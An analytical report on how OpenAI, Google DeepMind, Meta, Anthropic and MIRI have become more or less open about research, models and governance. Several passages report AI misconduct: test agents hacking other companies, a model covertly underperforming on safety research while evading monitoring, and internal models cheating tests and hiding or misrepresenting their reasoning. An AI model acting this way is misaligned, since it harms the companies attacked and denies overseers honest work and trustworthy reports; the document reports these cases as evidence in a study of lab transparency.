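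Competition had increased sharply by the time OpenAI released GPT-4. ChatGPT had become very popular after its launch in November 2022, Microsoft had announced another large investment in January 2023, and Google was preparing its own chatbot. In a filing that HackerNoon (2024) reposted, Musk alleged that OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret because it and Microsoft "stand to make a fortune" from selling the technology. Musk was suing OpenAI and owned a rival, so his claim about its motives needs independent support. Sutskever's remark provides some, because he had no reason to exaggerate the commercial motive.

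The details OpenAI withheld also suggest that competition was a motive. A spammer gains nothing from knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has, but a rival deciding how large a model to train might learn a lot. OpenAI could reply that the same facts would help a reckless developer catch up, which is close to Sutskever's argument in 2016. That reply is hard to test, because the reckless developer and the competitor would want the same information.

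Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's training data. Programmers had sued the company over a code-writing model in November 2022, and authors began suing over their books a few months after the GPT-4 report. But that fear can't explain why OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size.

OpenAI remained transparent about some things. It published a long system card on GPT-4's risks at the same time. In its tax return for the year, it listed the GPT-4 technical report as an example of "widely-impactful research" it had published.

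### Governing documents and the mission statement

US charities have to let the public see their yearly tax return, Form 990. The form also asks whether they make their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policies and financial statements available to the public. The law doesn't generally require this, so the answer shows what a charity is willing to disclose voluntarily. In its return for 2021, OpenAI answered "Documents available upon request".

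WIRED tested this in December 2023 by asking for the documents. OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and sent only a financial statement that left out most of its operations. WIRED reported this in January 2024, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* quotes a spokesperson's explanation that OpenAI followed "industry standards", which since 2022 had included not distributing additional internal documents to the public. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI changed its answer to "No documents available to the public except as required by law", and it gave the same answer for 2024.

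The refusal came after the board fired Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after a revolt by employees and investors. The conflict-of-interest policy might have shown how much power the new board had over Altman's outside investments. If the spokesperson was right about 2022, the disclosure policy changed before this crisis, but the crisis gave outsiders a much stronger reason to want the documents.

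This change is hard to attribute to competition or danger, because the documents would help neither rivals nor terrorists. Weber's theory that officials extend secrecy beyond any practical need fits much better. OpenAI's appeal to industry standards also fits the theory that organizations copy others in their field, although that depends on which field OpenAI meant. Private technology companies seldom publish their internal rules, but OpenAI was also a charity and had offered its documents for years.

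OpenAI's public tax returns had also become less informative as it changed its structure. The 2023 return covers the nonprofit parent, which reported two employees and revenue of about $5.4 million. More than 700 OpenAI staff had threatened to resign over Altman's firing that year, almost all of them employed by subsidiaries whose accounts are not in the return. So OpenAI could comply fully with charity disclosure rules while the public learned very little about its business.

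OpenAI also kept changing the mission statement in these returns. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns from 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 return, OpenAI said it was building AI as part of a larger community and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It dropped that sentence from the return for 2018, the year it published the Charter. In 2021 it replaced its aim of helping the world build safe AI with the aim of developing and deploying the technology itself.

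In the 2024 return, OpenAI states its mission in one sentence, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The statement no longer includes the word "safely", which OpenAI had added in 2022, or the phrase about being unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. OpenAI filed this version after its restructuring of October 28, 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, which has to consider its stated mission as well as profit.

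Fortune (2026) counted six changes in nine filings, while Willison describes five. OpenAI said in an earlier restructuring announcement, which Fortune quoted, that the words had changed "to serve the same goal", and it still writes about safety on its website. The edits alone therefore don't prove that it cares less about safety. The 2018 deletion is stronger evidence about transparency, because OpenAI removed a commitment to openness from a legal filing and left the rest of the statement in place.

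### What former employees could say

OpenAI also restricted what its former staff could reveal. In May 2024, soon after Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned with little explanation, the news site Vox reported on the agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the reporter, who had seen one. The agreement forbade former employees to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars.

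Altman apologized within days and said OpenAI would stop the practice (IT Brew, 2024). He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then obtained hundreds of documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. Altman may have signed without reading the clause, but his signature makes ignorance a weaker excuse. OpenAI later removed the clauses against criticism from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from them.

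OpenAI's restriction on criticism comes closer than anything else it did to Michels's prediction that leaders will try to control dissent. OpenAI could have protected its trade secrets with a normal confidentiality agreement, without stopping anyone from criticizing it. But rapid growth doesn't explain when the practice began. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019, according to a Vox report quoted by the blogger Hasnain. OpenAI had planned to have about 120 employees at the start of that year. In 2019 it also created the for-profit company, which gave staff equity that OpenAI could threaten to cancel. The new financial structure therefore explains the timing better than headcount does.

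### Moves in the other direction

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It didn't publish the training data, and the models were less capable than its best private ones.

Competition may have caused this release, although it had also helped to end earlier ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's products. Altman wrote soon afterwards that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but added that not all his colleagues agreed. The release is evidence against the idea that growth steadily makes an organization more secretive, because OpenAI's staff and revenue were still increasing rapidly at the time.

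In 2026 OpenAI became more open about its failures. In July it disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described how OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after one gained limited access to the internet. The company had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, also published in November, reported that an OpenAI model had done worse work on some safety research without revealing this, and that the company's monitoring had mostly missed it.

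Some of these disclosures were more voluntary than others. OpenAI could hardly have kept the July incident secret for long, because Hugging Face was the victim. But nobody outside the company could have noticed that a model was doing poor safety research, and OpenAI published that finding anyway. This is strong evidence that large organizations don't always hide what embarrasses them, though it doesn't show how many other problems OpenAI has kept private.

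Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the nonprofit kept a safety committee that can supposedly stop the company from releasing a model. The group called the July incident the new arrangement's most significant test yet. Even with a full description of what the AI agents did, the public wouldn't know whether the committee did its job.

OpenAI has not gone back to its 2019 practice. It still says very little about how it trains its leading models, and its score on the Transparency Index has fallen since 2023. It has become more open about risks and much less open about methods, and competition explains this better than a general preference for secrecy. OpenAI also stopped making its governing documents public, which doesn't fit that pattern.

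### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its founding promises. He lost in May 2026 because he had brought his claims after the legal deadline, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had made binding promises about openness or whether they had broken them.

The suit was still informative because both sides released documents to support their stories, though each quoted selectively. OpenAI shortened Sutskever's email in the main text of its 2024 post. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of taking snippets out of context from Brockman's private journal, which Musk had obtained through the lawsuit. The emails are real evidence, but people with a stake in the result chose many of the passages that became well known.

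### Did the founders always plan to close?

The founders may have believed in open research and given it up later, when they needed money and had rivals. Or they may have planned from the start to become secretive and praised openness mainly to attract staff. The emails give some support to both readings.

Sutskever clearly expected to share less, and the idea predated his email. In June 2015, six months before the launch, Altman suggested to Musk that they have an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI published. The founders wrote their launch announcement with recruitment in mind. Brockman thought it mainly had to appeal to researchers, or at least those they wanted to hire, and Musk told Altman that the whole point was to attract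 top talent.

However, they didn't keep this expectation private for long. In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk the answers he wanted to give a WIRED fact-checker, including that giving away research was the best approach in the short term but might not be in the longer term, for instance if a technology was potentially dangerous. Musk approved. This was the main point of Sutskever's email from eleven weeks earlier, and OpenAI published much the same view in its Charter in 2018. Brockman left out the email's point about recruitment, so the founders were more secretive about one of their motives than about the plan itself.

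That motive doesn't prove the founders were insincere. Bostrom listed attracting talented people among the ordinary benefits of publishing, and a founder can value openness for its own sake and because it helps with hiring. But people who joined because of the launch announcement had some reason to feel misled, since it gave no hint that the openness might be temporary. Todor Markov, who resigned from OpenAI after losing trust in its leaders, said in a court declaration that the company had used the Charter as a "smokescreen" to attract idealistic staff. He could report what the Charter had failed to prevent but had no direct knowledge of what the founders believed in 2015.

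The emails also don't show how widely the founders shared Sutskever's view. He sent his message to Altman, Brockman and Musk, and the released exchange ends with Musk's reply, "Yup", which could mean that he agreed with the whole email or only with its general direction.

Even if all four agreed, their plan doesn't explain most of what followed. Sutskever wanted to keep dangerous science from unscrupulous people as AI became more powerful. He was writing about research and didn't mention protecting revenue from competitors, so his argument doesn't justify refusing a request for the conflict-of-interest policy or silencing former employees. The GPT-2 decision follows his reasoning closely, but the GPT-4 decision follows it only partly, because by then OpenAI was citing competition as well as safety.

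The most likely explanation combines the two readings. The founders meant to publish freely at first and expected to hold back dangerous work later. When they came to depend on investors and customers, they could already justify secrecy on safety grounds, and they extended that justification to information whose main value was commercial. It is harder to say how much each motive mattered in 2020 and 2023, because the founders' emails that OpenAI has published come mostly from 2015 to 2018, before it had a product to protect.

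## Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI promised openness when it was small and abandoned much of it while its funding, staff and competition all grew. Three other labs started from different positions. Google DeepMind published freely for years inside a company that was already enormous, and Meta gave away the weights of its best language models. Anthropic never promised to publish research that makes AI more capable. If growth by itself makes labs secretive, all three should have disclosed less as they grew, however much they shared at first.

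### DeepMind's publication rules

Google already had tens of thousands of employees when it bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind kept publishing. Its best-known work is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used it, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Google's other AI lab, Google Brain, published the Transformer, the architecture OpenAI used for its GPT models.

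DeepMind made an early exception in May 2024, when it described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without releasing the code. Many scientists objected, and six months later DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the weights. The most likely reason for the delay was commercial, since a sister company was using the system to develop drugs.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules for all researchers. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes the main changes: DeepMind could hold certain papers back for six months, and researchers needed several approvals before publishing. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described three sorts of paper that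 had become hard to publish:

- papers that would help competitors, especially on generative AI;
- papers that made Gemini, Google's main family of models, look worse than its rivals;
- papers that revealed weaknesses in other companies' models.

Competition explains the first restriction, since rivals had built on Google's published Transformer research. The second restriction protects Gemini's reputation. Suppose a DeepMind researcher finds that Gemini answers medical questions less accurately than GPT-4. Publishing that result would lead some customers, such as a hospital choosing between the two models, to choose GPT-4. It wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or give OpenAI anything to copy.

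The scientists described a rule that depended on how Gemini compared with its competitors. A lab worried about danger would instead decide whether to publish a finding based on how hazardous it was, even if it embarrassed the company. Some results are both unflattering and dangerous, such as a reliable way to get past Gemini's safeguards, so either rule could block them.

Under the third restriction, DeepMind blocked some papers about flaws in ChatGPT to avoid appearing "hostile", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. This concern is about relations with other companies, and it would still apply after they had fixed the flaws. Danger could explain this restriction better than the first two, because attackers can exploit a published flaw. But security researchers usually deal with that danger by telling the developer privately and publishing once it has fixed the flaw.

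The scientists spoke anonymously, and people whose papers were blocked have a grievance. But DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. It said it still shared a great deal and remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

### Growth or competition at DeepMind?

ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. The merger made DeepMind larger and brought it closer to Google's products, and teams working on Gemini got more resources than teams doing research. Google had declared a "code red" a few months earlier, after ChatGPT appeared, so DeepMind grew and entered a commercial race at almost the same time.

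The extra approvals fit Greiner's theory that growing organizations add reviewers. But if size were the main cause, the new rules should have slowed papers on protein folding about as much as papers on language models. The scientists reported that DeepMind was strictest about generative AI, where it had the most to lose. DeepMind had also spent nine years inside a very large company before adopting the rules.

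Companies' retreat from academic publishing may have begun before ChatGPT. At the five conferences Coakley and colleagues studied, the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell. The remaining industry papers documented their methods more thoroughly than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest these papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, companies have kept publishing the work that matters least to their products, and the better documentation is weak evidence of how open they are with the rest.

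### DeepMind's practice in 2026

The public record for 2026 covers DeepMind's model documentation much better than its rules for papers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on April 2, but that there was still none a week later. Google published one later that month. In August, according to Fortune, British lawmakers accused the company of a "breach of trust" over the delay.

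Google has since published model cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one for Gemini 3 Pro dated November 18, 2025, the day Google released the model, and one for Gemini 4 Argon updated in October 2026. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions the training data, distribution and intended uses, and Google says it gives more essential information than earlier cards. Google also published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on severe risks. The framework behind that report covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes a more tentative approach to models that pursue their own aims.

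The improvement is uneven. For several topics, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. This is a reasonable way to avoid repetition if nothing has changed, but readers have to trust Google that nothing has. Google also continues to release its open Gemma models, including Gemma 4 in April 2026, but keeps the weights of its leading Gemini models private.

What happened to the six-month embargo is less clear. The pressures behind it have probably increased, because DeepMind fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. In August its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and the new head of daily operations reports directly to Google's chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers say the change moved power towards Google's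 headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

Google also moved a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access and independence. If Google starts treating risk findings as a public relations matter, the team's published work should become blander, but it is too early to tell.

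DeepMind also restricts what its staff can say. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which relays a Washington Post report from November 2026, says many employees had to sign a clause against disparaging the company to get the job. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion about it. The clause still applies after employees leave. Google said it didn't plan to enforce it against former employees and has begun leaving it out of new contracts, but it has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee said that if the clause can't be enforced, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

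The clause resembles the agreements OpenAI used until 2024, and it fits Michels's view that leaders try to control dissent. It has not stopped all public criticism. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in June 2026 and publicly blamed Google's contract with the Pentagon. Another DeepMind scientist, Andreas Kirsch, publicly called that contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". The clause is evidence of drift only if DeepMind introduced it after a period without one, and the reports don't give its start date.

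### Meta closes its models and reopens some

Meta released the first of its Llama language models in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights at first, but from Llama 2 onwards almost anyone could download them. Meta was then 19 years old and, despite staff cuts that year, still employed tens of thousands of people, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic. So a very large company was the most open of the leading American developers, at least about weights, though it was less open about training data.

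Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it lost relatively little by giving its AI models away. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that doing so did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business model. Outside developers built on Meta's Llama models, which gave the company influence over the field even as its rivals earned more by charging for theirs.

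Meta introduced Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and this time kept the weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Meta also didn't disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Life After Llama*.

One possible reason Meta closed Muse Spark is safety. Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Help with biological weapons is probably the most serious such concern for an open model, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. Meta was willing to discuss the model's risks in public, since it published a Safety & Preparedness Report on Muse Spark.

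The other reason is commercial, since a company that wants to sell access to a model has a strong reason not to give it away. Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI in 2025 and offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It let selected partners try a version of Muse Spark that their own software could call, which would put Meta in competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

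As with GPT-4, the commercial reason better explains what Meta withheld, since biological risk could justify keeping the weights private but not the model's size. Meta's next steps also make safety a less convincing explanation. On August 10, four months after withholding Muse Spark's weights, it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop. It also said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market at the time. If Muse Spark's weights were too dangerous to release in April, those of a more advanced version should have been at least as dangerous in August. Meta might have developed better safeguards, or decided that equally capable Chinese models made its caution pointless, but either explanation would need evidence.

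Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a 6,500-word essay, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be better than Chinese ones. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests commercial motives as well. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it needed to regain momentum and reassure investors.

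Steady pressure from growth can't explain why Meta closed its best model and then promised to open a better one within four months. Competition can explain both decisions if its effect depends on a company's position. A company near the front protects its methods and sells access, whereas one that has fallen behind may gain more from the attention and outside developers that an open model attracts. This explanation is suspiciously flexible, since it can account for either choice afterwards. But it does predict that Meta will keep more of its best models closed if it succeeds in selling access to them. Google is a partial counterexample, because it also fell behind in 2026 and still kept Gemini's weights private. However, Google already had a large business selling access to Gemini, so it had more to lose.

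### What Anthropic publishes and withholds

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It has never released the weights of its Claude models. Anthropic is therefore secretive about its methods, but it was never very open about them, so this is mostly not a change from its early years.

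By the 2025 Transparency Index, though, Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy had changed to competitive advantage and intellectual property. The old and new reasons can both be true, since a method that helps a rival catch up also speeds up AI progress. But the commercial reason became more important once Anthropic had a large business to protect, and a lab concerned only with safety would have been willing to disclose more about, for example, its energy use.

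Anthropic publishes much more about safety, including studies of how models work internally and experiments on whether they deceive people. It also publishes system cards with its models and has described its governance, in which a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors. In 2026 it added longer reports on the risks of its models as a group. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) called one of these a "sabotage report". It covered the harm a model might do without a human asking for it.

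In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page document that raised its estimate of the risk of models pursuing harmful aims in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an internal model, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in what models can do. Publishing this admission suggests that Anthropic was not concerned only with its image.

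Still, a long report can leave readers unable to check its conclusions. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests a good standard, which is that an outsider should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has only a summary of the company's judgement. Anthropic's admission about its tests weakens the first step, since a test that most models pass can't measure a behaviour well. This limits what Anthropic knows as well as what it discloses.

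Anthropic has also disclosed failures. In July 2026 it said that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing, while running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. It has said much less about what it would do if a model escaped. Guidelight AI Standards graded five labs on their published plans for containing an escape. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, according to ZURB. A lawyer quoted there said one possible reason is that a company can face a claim of deceptive marketing if it breaks a very specific promise. Legal caution could therefore make a lab more willing to describe a past incident than to promise how it would respond to a future one.

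Concern about danger explains some of Anthropic's other decisions well. In 2026 it said that its Mythos model had quickly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it let only a group of trusted partners use the full version. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, told the public what worried it, and showed the model to outsiders who could fix the flaws. OpenAI had handled GPT-2 similarly, although it later released that model's weights, which Anthropic didn't do with Mythos.

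Anthropic's disclosures have to satisfy both investors and governments. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing quickly and governments that their models were acceptably safe. Anthropic has since listed on Nasdaq. A listed company has to publish far more about its finances, but it also has more reason to have lawyers check every sentence about risk.

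### Comparing the three labs

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shared at first | Research papers and some code | Llama's weights, with some details of training | Safety research, but little on capabilities |
| What changed | Stricter rules for papers, reported in 2025; fuller model cards from November 2025 | Closed Muse Spark in April 2026; some open models again from August | More evidence about risk in 2026; methods still private |
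| Stated reason | Balancing research with strategic and competitive interests | For caution, safety; for reopening, spreading control of AI and competing with China | At first, not speeding up AI progress; later, also protecting intellectual property |
| Likely competing reason | Protecting Gemini's reputation | Selling access, then regaining lost ground | Keeping an advantage over rivals |

Of the three labs, only DeepMind clearly moved from openness to secrecy, and only in its research papers. Its model cards improved while its rules for papers were strict. Meta changed direction twice. Anthropic published its most detailed evidence about risk while it was growing very fast.

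The three labs are more alike in what they withhold. Each keeps its best training methods private once it sells, or hopes to sell, access to the resulting models. They are more willing to publish documents about risk, which reassure governments and customers, and sharing them usually hurts the lab less. A company's source of revenue predicts both patterns better than its headcount does. However, three companies are too few to establish a rule, and all of them were reacting to the same rivals.

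### Models that stay inside the lab

Labs publish most of their documents about a model when they release it. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally can therefore keep all its usual promises without telling the public anything about it.

This matters more as the gap between internal and public models grows. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at both companies doubt that their companies can safely release their best internal models, which are far more powerful than the public ones. Some insiders thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

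The employees worry partly about measurement. Training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model gets better at passing them by cheating. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If that is right, a company that wants to publish evidence about these models may not have any that is reliable.

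One proposal inside the industry is for companies to keep their most powerful models to themselves and give outsiders access only through products for particular kinds of work, such as science. This would reduce the risk that customers misuse the models. It would also give a few companies exclusive use of the best models, which is commercially valuable because the models can write code and help with AI research. Danger and competition would then both be reasons to keep a model private, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had led to the decision.

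An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The models in the July 2026 incidents were being tested when they attacked other companies. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, pointed out that labs often run internal models without the safeguards they use on public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported his suggestion that the test results labs publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. So even a complete system card might describe a safer version of the model than the one employees had been using for months.

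Anthropic's August report went beyond disclosures tied to model releases by describing the internal model that its tests could no longer assess well. The company called it "Model 2" and said it was a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks. Employees used it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and producing data. Anthropic had no plans to release it but did not cite danger as the reason, telling Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

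This was more than most rules about released models would require, but Anthropic chose which internal model to describe and how much to reveal. Outsiders can't tell how many similar models it has, or whether Model 2 was the most worrying. OpenAI has likewise published accounts of serious incidents involving internal models without listing all the models it uses.

When a company discloses information about a model only upon release, disclosure also depends on what the company counts as a release. Google's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, even though people outside the company could use it, because, according to a footnote, Google released it only as an experimental model. A purely internal model is even less likely to get a card.

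Proposals for outside oversight can have the same gap. In 2026, Hassabis proposed a system for overseeing frontier models. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* includes one critic's question about whether a company would be exempt if it never released a model and used it only to develop more powerful AI. With such an exemption, a company could reduce what it has to disclose by delaying releases, even if its internal work became riskier.

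Scores like the Transparency Index can't capture this kind of secrecy either, because they cover models the public knows about. Suppose Heron, the imaginary lab, releases three models a year and publishes a full system card for each. It then trains a fourth, more powerful model, uses it to do most of its research, and publishes nothing about it. Heron's score stays the same, even though its most important model is now secret. Outsiders would notice the change only if Heron reported on its models when it started using them internally, including those it never planned to sell.

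## Safety nonprofits and their funders

Safety nonprofits can grow without selling a frontier model, so they help separate the effects of growth from those of commercial competition. Three have described in detail how they came to withhold information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker and one of the main funders of AI safety work. Epoch AI measures what AI models can do and how fast they are improving.

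### MIRI stops publishing by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed such an AI would also be more moral than people. Yudkowsky soon decided this assumption was wrong. From about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI pursue the goals its designers intend. It published mostly mathematics. One well-known result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has proved.

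In November 2018 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety (Soares, 2018). Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first research organization to stop openly publishing all its findings. Three months later OpenAI withheld a single model, GPT-2, for nine months. MIRI's policy was broader and had no end date.

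Besides danger, Soares argued that MIRI was in a hurry, and that explaining unfinished ideas took time researchers could spend having new ones. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's discoveries about electromagnetism, which Faraday recorded in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could ignore these notes until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI had been cautious about its results for years, and had reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether to publish logical induction. Researchers who worried about where a line of thought might lead tended to avoid it. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before publishing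 it. These reports are weak evidence that secrecy improved the research, because they came from people who already worried about publishing and MIRI didn't compare the quality of the ideas.

### The information-hazard argument

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Soares's argument about danger spans several pages of his post, but its main steps are these:

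1. To align advanced AI, researchers need a much clearer basic understanding of how a mind pursues goals.
2. The same understanding might help people build more powerful AI.
3. Researchers can't reliably tell in advance which ideas will have this effect, because the consequences of a basic idea can take years to appear.
4. More powerful AI could be catastrophic if it arrives before anyone knows how to align it.
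5. MIRI can publish an idea later, but it can't take back an idea it has published.
6. Few outsiders would use MIRI's unfinished ideas, so delaying publication costs little.

*Conclusion:* MIRI should keep its results private until it has a specific reason to release them.

Soares illustrated the second step with two analogies. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, to show how large the error might be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster. Soares thought that if alignment research produced ideas like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered the machine learning methods that can recognize a cat in a photograph, though it can't do so by itself. He found it plausible that MIRI's ideas would turn out to be like probability theory.

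The last step matters as much as the danger. Suppose MIRI has 100 results, and two of them would each do 50 units of harm by speeding up dangerous AI, for a total of 100. If publishing each of the other 98 does 2 units of good, the total good is 196 units, so MIRI should publish everything. If each does only half a unit of good, the total is 49, so MIRI should keep everything private. Publishing only the 98 harmless results would be better still, but according to the third step, nobody can reliably pick them out.

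The argument also depends on how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Soares conceded that if existing methods were about to produce it, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence anyone else's AI, so publishing them would be less dangerous. He didn't want to rely on a policy that was safe only in that case, but that is also the case in which his claim that MIRI had to hurry is strongest. Someone unsure of the timing can reasonably worry about both the danger of publishing and the need to hurry, though no single forecast makes both concerns strong. In hindsight, publishing looks less dangerous than it did in 2018, because AI has since advanced mainly through deep learning, to which MIRI was seeking an alternative.

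### Objections to MIRI's secrecy

One objection is that outsiders can't judge research they can't see. Soares accepted that donors would find it harder to know whether MIRI's work deserved support, and that MIRI would get less useful feedback from outside scientists. He replied that people who had read its published papers often misunderstood their purpose, so they weren't benefiting much anyway. This reasonably answers the complaint about lost feedback, but it doesn't address accountability, because donors who can't improve the research may still need to know whether it is making progress.

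Another objection is that secrecy slows the growth of the field. In the online discussion of the policy, someone planning a dissertation on related problems worried about duplicating work that MIRI had already done in private. Another reader pointed out that many of the people who would make breakthroughs were not yet researchers, and that they learned the subject from MIRI's writing. This reader thought even rough notes would help, once MIRI was confident they were safe to publish.

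Soares listed slower progress elsewhere and duplicated effort among the costs. He argued that most people motivated by AI safety were already trying to influence or expand the field, so MIRI could do more good by working directly on the central problems. He said it could share its ideas once they had become clear, as Maxwell's equations had. He also invited researchers who shared MIRI's interests to get in touch or apply for a job. But the invitation only helps people who already know enough to be interested, and the plan to share ideas later only helps if they become clear.

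Soares's explanation of the timing is the best evidence that growth played a part. He said MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because it would have made fundraising, recruitment and outreach harder. By 2018 money was less of a constraint, and MIRI no longer saw outreach as its main strength. This resembles Quinn and Cameron's point that a young organization needs outside support more than an established one does. Growth reduced the drawbacks of secrecy for MIRI, which wanted it out of concern about danger and a wish to work faster.

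### A private project fails

MIRI had been optimistic about the private research. When Soares announced the policy, he wrote that nobody working on the research expected it to end soon. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted him as saying that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory.

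Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most attempts to rebuild a field's foundations fail. But it meant that other researchers learned that MIRI's approach had not worked without learning much about what it had tried, so they could neither suggest an explanation nor be sure of avoiding the same mistakes. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's move to secrecy would be useful because it would generate data about the consequences. However, MIRI is only one case, and nobody knows how an open version of the same project would have gone.

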